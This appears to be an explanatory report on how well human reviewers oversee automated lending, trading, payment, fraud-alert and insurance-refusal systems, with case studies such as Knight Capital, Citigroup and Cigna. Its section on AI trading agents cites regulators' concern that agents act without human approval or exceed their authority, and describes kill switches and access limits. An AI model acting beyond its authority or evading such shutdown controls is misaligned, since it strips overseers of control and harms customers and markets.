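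Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider. Their customers' scores from a separate credit agency also improved by two to three points more. These suppliers moved credit towards customers whom the software rated lower, so caution alone does not explain the results.

Suppliers may know things that a credit model doesn't, because they may visit a customer's premises, see its orders change from week to week, or hear about its plans. One supplier had recorded a customer's message that began "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys" and thanked the supplier for generous terms. Such a promise is weak evidence from a stranger, but it can mean more to someone who has dealt with the customer before. Suppliers were more likely to have written comments about the customers whose credit they moved furthest from the recommendation.

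The results fit this explanation. The improvement was concentrated among private companies with no social media accounts, the group with the least public information. For listed companies, and for private companies with social media accounts, the extra discretion made no measurable difference to payment. A more capable model that draws on more sources might reduce the advantage further.

Discretion made late payment worse among customers for whom several suppliers were competing. But total orders also grew by 68% more for suppliers with the slider than for those without it, so some may have accepted a greater risk in return for sales. The software predicted only whether customers would pay on time, so a supplier who departed from its advice for a good commercial reason could still appear to have made a mistake. The 68% figure is very large for such a short period and needs confirmation.

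Missing outcomes were less of a problem in this experiment. Suppliers mostly changed the amount of credit instead of refusing it, so Costello and colleagues could still see how most customers paid. Their results may not apply to mortgages or personal loans, because trade credit is short-term and carries no interest. Costello and colleagues also did not register their plan for comparing groups of customers in advance, and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

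The two trials conflict less than they appear to. The car underwriters assessed applications from thousands of dealerships and had a reason to underprice risky loans, whereas the suppliers had their own dealings with the customers whose credit they changed.

### When the officer has the final say

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers receive an AI's advice and then decide. The company used officers alone until 2020, then AI alone until mid-2023. A cap on interest rates limited how much the company could charge risky borrowers, and the AI began to reject so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. The company therefore hired new officers to make the final decision.

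The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. An officer then spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer may learn something there that is not in the data.

The officers' decisions on loans approved in 2024 earned less on average than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers did better than the AI on 52% of loans, but their losses on the others were larger than those gains. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the officers approved.

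These figures don't show whether the company was right to bring people back. It wanted to lend to more customers, so a slightly lower profit on each loan might have been acceptable. The sample also includes only approved loans. It omits any bad loans that officers prevented by refusing applicants the AI would have accepted, and any good borrowers they turned away, so the officers' true contribution could be better or worse than the average suggests.

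Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added more value when their notes contained information about the borrower's supply chain, support from relatives or the reason for a lawsuit. Officers added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. Results were worse at the end of the day on Fridays, when officers may have been trying to meet weekly targets.

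Officers also did worse on applications from unfamiliar industries and on those they handled during the busiest hours or in the half-hour before dinner. The effects of tiredness were small, and all of these findings are correlations. But they suggest inexpensive changes, such as matching officers to industries they know and spreading difficult applications across the day.

In July 2024, the company began to judge officers explicitly on how many of their loans defaulted as well as how many they approved. Afterwards, private information added more value and most of the problems linked to incentives shrank. But complexity and tiredness did more damage than before, perhaps because officers now had more to consider.

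Chen and colleagues also describe a study by Liu of another small business lender, in which a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers. The officers used fewer of the available figures than the model did and gave too much weight to the most striking ones. This is a reason to let software handle the figures while officers concentrate on what they can learn from the borrower.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. Such encouragement could help where officers accept advice too readily. It seems less likely to help the Chinese company, whose officers already approved many loans against the AI's advice.

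### Can overseers correct a discriminatory system?

A lender might accept somewhat lower profits if its officers prevented software from treating people unfairly. To test whether human overseers would do this, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

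The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and could return any amount. The researchers used the results to train two versions of a lending system. The discriminatory version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the fair version used neither characteristic. They built similar hiring systems using applicants' scores on an arithmetic task.

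Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with help from the fair system, the discriminatory system or neither. The banking participants received more money if the person they chose had returned more of the loan. The researchers told participants whether their system used gender and nationality, and showed how it had graded each applicant.

The participants did not correct the discriminatory system. They followed it at least as often as the fair one, and it shifted their choices towards men and Germans. Yet even when its grades most strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. A reviewer can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still pass on some of its bias.

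The size of the gender effect is less clear. Without AI, participants overall slightly favoured women, although those in banking did not. The paper reports that the discriminatory system turned this preference into discrimination against women. The detailed results in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), show this reversal mainly among male participants. In both, the system moved choices in favour of men.

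Before the experiment, German participants tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italian participants tended to prefer Italians. These preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they used the fair system, the discriminatory system or no AI. The fair system removed the overall gender bias, but German participants still favoured Germans. Reviewers who can see an applicant's nationality can still let it affect their decision, even if the software doesn't use it.

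The banking participants would have earned more by simply following either system:

| Average repayment on a loan of 100 | No AI | Discriminatory AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the participants chose | 109 | 110 | 107 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 120 | 115 |

The participants' choices without AI were not significantly better than random ones. This makes them a poor model of experienced loan officers, who don't normally predict how much strangers will voluntarily return in a game. The participants also couldn't interview applicants or look for information that the software lacked. The study may also overstate the AI's advantage, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same group of applicants.

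In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described how they make decisions at work. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals often put their company's interests before fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. A bank that expects its officers to challenge discrimination would therefore need to tell them so and support them when they do.

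Software can also reduce discrimination by lenders. Research that Jansen and colleagues cite found that automated lenders discriminated less than traditional ones. When a major automated mortgage system dropped restrictions on some applicants, approvals rose without a noticeable increase in credit risk. The effect was stronger where people were less involved in the application, and racial minorities appeared to benefit more. But automation reduces discrimination only if its designers choose suitable data and rules.

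### Unrecorded overrides at Earnest

In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about both its software and its underwriters. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office accused the company of failing to test its models for unequal effects on different groups (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

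The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how overrides allegedly worked at Earnest. The company's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the models on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no policy on how to balance them and no practice of recording exceptions.

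An underwriter could, for example, offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the model recommended a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes. In internal messages, underwriters discussed their colleagues' biases and their own uncertainty about whether to approve an application. Without records, the company could not reliably tell whether an override reflected useful knowledge or prejudice.

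The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly to replicate the company's earlier lending decisions. If those decisions were inconsistent or biased, the model could repeat their flaws for every applicant, even if Earnest then removed the underwriters who had made them.

The alleged discrimination came from the automated system as well as from underwriters' overrides. Until September 2017, one model used the average loan default rate of the institution an applicant had attended, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to receive a penalty. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, before anyone assessed whether they could repay. An underwriter who reviewed only the applications that passed this stage could not have corrected those refusals.

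Employees also had trouble explaining refusals. US law requires a lender to give specific reasons, but the menu Earnest's staff chose from did not contain every reason the company used. According to the state, staff sometimes selected a different reason because the real one was missing. When software failed to produce an explanation, an employee had to work out what to tell the applicant without being able to see how the model had produced the decision.

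*Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, a note by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, places the case among the actions states have taken as federal enforcement has declined. The settlement requires Earnest to test its underwriting models every year for unfair effects. For each application, the company must keep a record of the information it used, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, and the decision. If it makes a loan, it must also keep a record of the price and repayment history.

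These records should make it much easier to find similar applicants whom Earnest treated differently. They could also show whether the loans Earnest approved against a model's recommendation were sound.

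## Can a person stop a trading or payment error in time?

A person can rarely stop the first faulty trade but can often stop later ones. Trading software sends orders in microseconds or milliseconds, a person takes seconds to react, and a firm may take many minutes to find a fault. Firms therefore depend on automatic limits that people set in advance. People have more time to check payments, but in 2020 three people at Citibank approved one that sent out almost $900 million by mistake.

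### Why nobody approves each order

In 2012, malfunctioning software at Knight Capital, a US broker, made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. A person who spent five seconds checking each trade would need about 5,600 hours, nearly three years of full-time work. Checking them as they happened would take about 7,400 people. Many orders would be useless after a five-second wait because prices would have moved.

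Software checks each order before it leaves the firm. It compares the order's price with the market price, its size with a maximum, and the firm's total exposure with a cap. A *hard block* stops the trader from sending the order, while a *soft block* is a warning the trader can dismiss.

If bad orders get through, the firm can use a *kill switch*, which cancels its outstanding orders and prevents new ones. Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. In the US, trading in all shares normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

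People choose these thresholds and decide when to restart after a firm has used its kill switch. They are over the loop for individual orders and on the loop for the system as a whole. Tightening a limit blocks more bad orders but also more good ones.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's trouble began with a routine software update, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight didn't require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the missed server.

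The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not tested the function again. If activated, Power Peg would keep trading after an order was complete.

On 1 August, the first day of trading with the new code, Knight's systems began emailing staff at about 8:01 a.m. They sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to act, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and people generally didn't read them.

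When the market opened, the eighth server began trading repeatedly on 212 customer orders it had already filled. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them.

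Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The guess was understandable, since the trouble had started on the new code's first day, but removing the code caused incoming orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop set at $2 million could have acted within about a second. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

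The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff can disconnect a system without knowing what is wrong with it. If a needless five-minute stop cost a firm $1 million in lost business, and five more minutes of a real fault cost $50 million, stopping would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault was more than about 2%. A firm can do this calculation in advance, so that staff don't have to do it for the first time during a crisis.

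### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's financial conduct regulator, the FCA, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the value field, but its data feed was down. The software used a price of −1 instead, so the field displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

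A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at five seconds each would have taken about an hour. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader dismissed all the soft ones with one click. The warning about the basket's total value could not have helped much, because it gave no figure due to the missing data. A last confirmation box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

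The $444 billion ended up as follows:

| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them before they reached the trading algorithm | $248 billion |
| The algorithm's system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled them | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold the shares | $1.4 billion |

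The trader was in the loop and approved the order twice, but this review was nominal because the trader hadn't taken in what the screens showed. Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, including more than half before any trading began, but Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the sale, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

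The staff who monitored trading did little better. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error. That desk received 284 alerts in about six seconds and did not pass them on. As the market fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, then followed up four hours later.

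The trader discovered the error at 09:07, about 11 minutes after placing the order. A risk screen should have shown that the desk stood to gain from rising share prices, with an exposure of about $1.1 billion. Instead it showed an exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction, and the figure was growing fast. The trader knew what the number should have been and went back to look for the mistake. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10:30. Some orders were still unfilled because the algorithm was spreading the sale over the whole day.

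A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London desk added one 11 days after the error. But the new limit was $4 billion, almost 70 times the intended sale, so a trader who entered $580 million instead of $58 million would still get past it. Catching such a plausible mistake requires someone who knows what the order was for.

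Firms also need to keep their limits up to date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was causing large price swings, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have reduced the amount sold.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it another £33.9 million. The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

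### A payment that three people approved

Citibank, also part of Citigroup, administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020, it meant to pay the lenders some interest and move the outstanding principal, about $894 million, into an internal account. *In re Citibank* (2022), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, explains that the easiest way to do this was to record in the software that Revlon was repaying the whole loan. The software would then send the principal to the lenders unless staff suppressed the payment.

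Citibank had a "six-eye" procedure for such transactions. One person entered the payment, a second verified it and a senior manager gave final approval. The trial judge found that staff needed to change three settings to keep the principal inside the bank, but had changed only one. All three people believed this was enough, and the bank sent the principal out.

Three reviewers who share a wrong belief about the software offer little more protection than one. Software that compared the money coming in with the money going out could have worked better at Citibank. Revlon had sent the bank only enough to cover the interest, so the check would have found a huge mismatch. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking a similar control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it.

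Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Managers acting for lenders who had received about $500 million refused to return it. They had a strong reason to keep it, because Revlon's finances were so poor that its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. The trial court ruled in 2021 that they could keep the money, but the appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reports that Citibank settled with the remaining ten lenders that December, 28 months after the payment.

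If the payment had taken two days to become final, Citibank could have cancelled it the next day instead of going to court. Delaying every payment would be expensive for people who need the money, so a bank might hold only those that are both large and unusual, such as early repayment of a loan by a company close to insolvency. Making payments reversible would also give reviewers more time, but recipients could not safely spend money that the sender might take back.

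A delay protects less against trading errors. Shares and money may change hands a day after a trade, but the two sides have already agreed the price. A firm that wants to reverse the trade usually has to make an opposite one at the current price.

### The tasks that trading rules give to people

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires US brokers to have controls that stop an order before it enters the market if it would breach a financial limit or appears to be a mistake. Brokers must review how well these controls work at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Software therefore checks individual orders, and people are responsible for the limits it applies.

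That review can also be a formality. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The chief executive did not notice this drafting error, and eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar one. In earlier reviews, Knight had largely listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

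Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the market access rule.

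The EU's detailed rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in 2018, give people more specific tasks. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and any major change to one. Traders and a separate risk team must monitor orders in real time and receive alerts within five seconds, and the firm must have a kill switch. Before a firm sends an order that its own limits have blocked, the risk team must verify it and a designated person must authorise it.

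Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. The deadline for alerts seems the least useful of these requirements, since Citigroup's alerts arrived within seconds and nobody acted on them. A second person's approval might have helped more, because a colleague who hadn't typed the order would have had less reason to assume that $196 billion was correct.

### AI agents that trade and pay

Newer AI agents can choose and carry out trades or payments without following fixed rules. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, first discussed these agents in a December 2025 report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The *GenAI* section of FINRA's report listed the risk that agents would act without human approval or exceed their authority. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to restrict what agents can do.

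FINRA's next annual report, in December 2026, was more specific. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that the report's suggested practices include detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no agent access to systems for trading, making payments or changing accounts. An agent without access to the payment system can't send a mistaken payment, even if its reviewer is inattentive.

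These are suggestions, and some firms may not follow them. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, says firms are beginning to explore agents that execute trades, with "varying levels of human oversight". A firm that strictly followed the December 2026 suggestion could not use these agents.

Private investors can already use such agents. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that on 27 May 2026 the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit these agents. In June, seven Democratic members of Congress asked the SEC how it would oversee this kind of trading and raised concerns about brokers' responsibilities.

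The market access rule covers orders from a broker's customers as well as its own, so a broker's automatic limits should still apply when an AI agent places the order. But a limit meant to protect the broker and the market may be far too high to protect one customer's savings. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip. A customer could prevent this by requiring their approval for any transfer above a low limit, which would leave them few enough requests to read each one properly.

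The Bank of England is more concerned about many agents acting at once. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, warned that agents reacting in unison could make price swings larger (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). She said new regulation might be necessary. The Bank also warned that relying on human oversight might no longer be realistic, according to an RT report in the Philippine Times' *AI agents could trigger market meltdown*. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined the risk that agents at different institutions would respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

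A reviewer inside one firm is badly placed to prevent a sell-off that builds up across many firms. If agents at 100 firms each decide to sell $50 million of the same shares, every order may be sensible and within its firm's limits, but together they amount to $5 billion. Only an exchange or regulator that can see the whole market is likely to recognise the pattern in time.

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering kill switches that would shut down AI trading agents in an emergency. These could stop a wave of selling before anyone understood its cause. But some of the agents might be buying, and switching those off would leave fewer buyers and could push prices down further. Regulators would therefore need to decide in advance which agents to stop, who may give the order, and which conditions must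 be met before trading resumes.

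## What happens when reviewers must clear thousands of automated cases?

Reviewers with thousands of cases to clear tend to choose whichever answer takes the least effort. For staff who handle money-laundering alerts or drug warnings, many of which are false alarms, that usually means dismissing them, while for doctors who sign an insurer's refusals, it means agreeing with the software. Requiring a person to review every case doesn't prevent this unless the person has time to read the case and can disagree without being penalised.

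### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a bank's software screens a million transactions, of which 1,000 are criminal. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 900 of the 1,000. Its specificity is 99%, so it also flags 1% of the 999,000 lawful transactions, which adds 9,990 false alarms. The bank's analysts receive 10,890 alerts, and only 8.3% of them are real.

At ten minutes an alert, the analysts need 1,815 hours, about a year's work for one person. A bank that handled a million transactions every day would need about 260 analysts, each reviewing alerts for seven hours a day. The bank can reduce this work much more by cutting false alarms than by finding more criminals:

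| Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts | Real alerts | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 10,890 | 900 (8.3%) | 1,815 |
| 99% | 99% | 10,980 | 990 (9.0%) | 1,830 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1,899 | 900 (47%) | 317 |

Human review is clearly worthwhile here because about 92% of the alerts are wrong, so even a mediocre analyst will remove far more errors than they add. But an analyst who closed every alert unread would also be right 92% of the time, and would let all 900 flagged criminal transactions through. A manager who rechecked ten of that analyst's closed alerts would have a 42% chance of finding no mistakes.

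### Money-laundering alerts

Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities. Their software typically raises alerts using fixed rules, such as a limit on cash deposits, and an analyst closes each alert or investigates further. The trade magazine Retail Banker International repeats a common estimate that 95% of these alerts are false. A survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking trade group, gives some support for a figure like that. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) reported that 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Several alerts can lead to a single report, so the share of useful alerts was probably somewhat higher than 4%.

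A bank short of analysts may be tempted to generate fewer alerts. In 2018, US authorities penalised U.S. Bank for capping its alerts according to how many staff it had to review them. The bank had tested transactions just below its cut-off and found that between 30% and 80% of those it reviewed deserved a report, but it then stopped the tests. The analysts could have read every alert carefully and still missed these transactions, because managers had set the cut-off to suit the size of the team.

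TD Bank's failures were larger. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2024), the bank understaffed its anti-money-laundering work from 2013 to 2024 and left thousands of suspicious activities unresolved and unreported for years. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* reports that 92% of transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank had held spending down under what it called a "flat cost paradigm". FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, found that TD Bank had failed to report suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. More analysts would have helped with the unresolved cases, but not with the unmonitored transactions, for which the software raised no alerts.

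Machine learning can rank alerts so that analysts read the most suspicious ones first. If the top 3,000 of the 10,890 alerts contained 810 of the 900 real ones, reading only those 3,000 would take 500 hours instead of 1,815. The bank would miss another 90 criminal transactions, so it would need to check a sample of the alerts it had set aside.

HSBC reports that a system it developed with Google finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as its old rules, with 60% fewer false alarms. The improvement is plausible because fixed rules are crude, but these are the bank's own figures, and they can't include laundering that both systems missed. A model trained on analysts' past decisions can also reproduce their mistakes. Most of the Nordic banks surveyed by the consultancy EY plan to invest in AI for this work, and they expect the number of alerts to rise over the next two years.

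### Drug and sepsis warnings

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings.

Many of these overrides are correct. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, had experts review a sample of overrides, and the experts judged about half of them appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy warnings but only 12% for warnings about drugs and kidney function. A hospital that looked only at its total override rate would miss this difference. Hospitals need to remove many of the allergy warnings and find out why doctors ignore the kidney warnings.

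Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to predict. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic patient records, sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with about 7% of all patients. Doctors therefore learned little from an alert, only partly because sepsis was rare.

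Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, so the Michigan figures don't describe its later software. Another system, TREWS, has produced more encouraging results. *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes after Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covered five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study adjusted for how ill the patients were, but hospitals didn't assign fast responses at random. Staff may have confirmed the clearest cases first, and those may also have been the easiest to treat.

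### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, did this with a system called PXDX. Software checked each test or procedure against a list of the conditions Cigna would pay to have it used for. If the patient's condition wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

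All 300,000 refusals would have taken doctors about 100 hours. Cigna allowed four minutes on its dashboards for a prior authorisation (a request for approval before treatment), according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. At that pace, the same claims would have taken 20,000 hours. Some of Cigna's doctors complained that four minutes wasn't enough to do a good job.

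Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Denying payment is different from denying care, but a patient who unexpectedly owes several hundred dollars may avoid the next test.

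Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who helped create the system, defended it as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims instead. Patients had therefore been protected by the cost of a proper review, and batch signing removed that protection. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 for each refusal.

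The list may have been right in most cases, but a doctor who signed a refusal without opening the file couldn't have noticed an exception. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in one patient, Nick van Terheyden. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because there was no earlier record of the deficiency. An independent doctor overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

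Patients have sued Cigna in California over PXDX. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Most insurers' software is more sophisticated than a list. nH Predict, built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth.

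The lawsuit alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which Potter traces to the share of appealed refusals that patients won. The suit also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Anywhere from almost none to almost all of the other 9,980 refusals could have been wrong. The 90% rate may not apply to them, because patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal.

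Potter also reports that private Medicare plans as a whole, which cover older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so at least 9.6% of all refusals were reversed. This figure is more useful because it is a minimum that doesn't depend on guesses about the patients who didn't appeal. But some reversals may have followed new information, so the first reviewer wasn't necessarily wrong.

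The more serious allegation is that staff had a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* attributes this to internal documents obtained by the health news site STAT, and Potter writes that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to an average across patients, an employee who extended one person's stay would have had to shorten someone else's.

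UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

No court has decided who is right. The judge dismissed several claims under state law but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI review board did, but not the source code. The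 order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as software, so the increase doesn't show what the software alone did.

The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial in December 2027 under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The documents on pay and discipline may reveal more than nH Predict's code about whether staff could disagree with it.

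### Laws that require a clinician to review refusals

California responded to such cases with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. According to the California Senate, the law requires a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must also consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which seems to rule out signing a batch of refusals without opening the files. But the law sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could show a doctor each file for 20 seconds and say that the doctor had considered it. Much therefore depends on whether regulators check how long reviews take and how often doctors disagree with the software.

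The first results from a large scheme with a similar requirement come from WISeR, a pilot that CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, began in six states in January 2026. Doctors there now need advance approval for 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests, often with AI. Software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal. One of the companies told HFMA, a healthcare finance association, that its software never refuses a request and passes on those it can't clear.

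This selective referral puts the clinician where a mistake would harm the patient most. Some evidence suggests that the review has an effect. The AASM, a sleep medicine association, cites a *Washington Post* analysis of requests in Texas, where the approval rate rose from 62% initially to 84% after human review. If those figures describe the same requests, reviewers approved 58% of those not approved at first. This is very different from Cigna's batch signing. The final rate was still below the 92% average for private Medicare plans, as expected for services chosen because they are often unnecessary.

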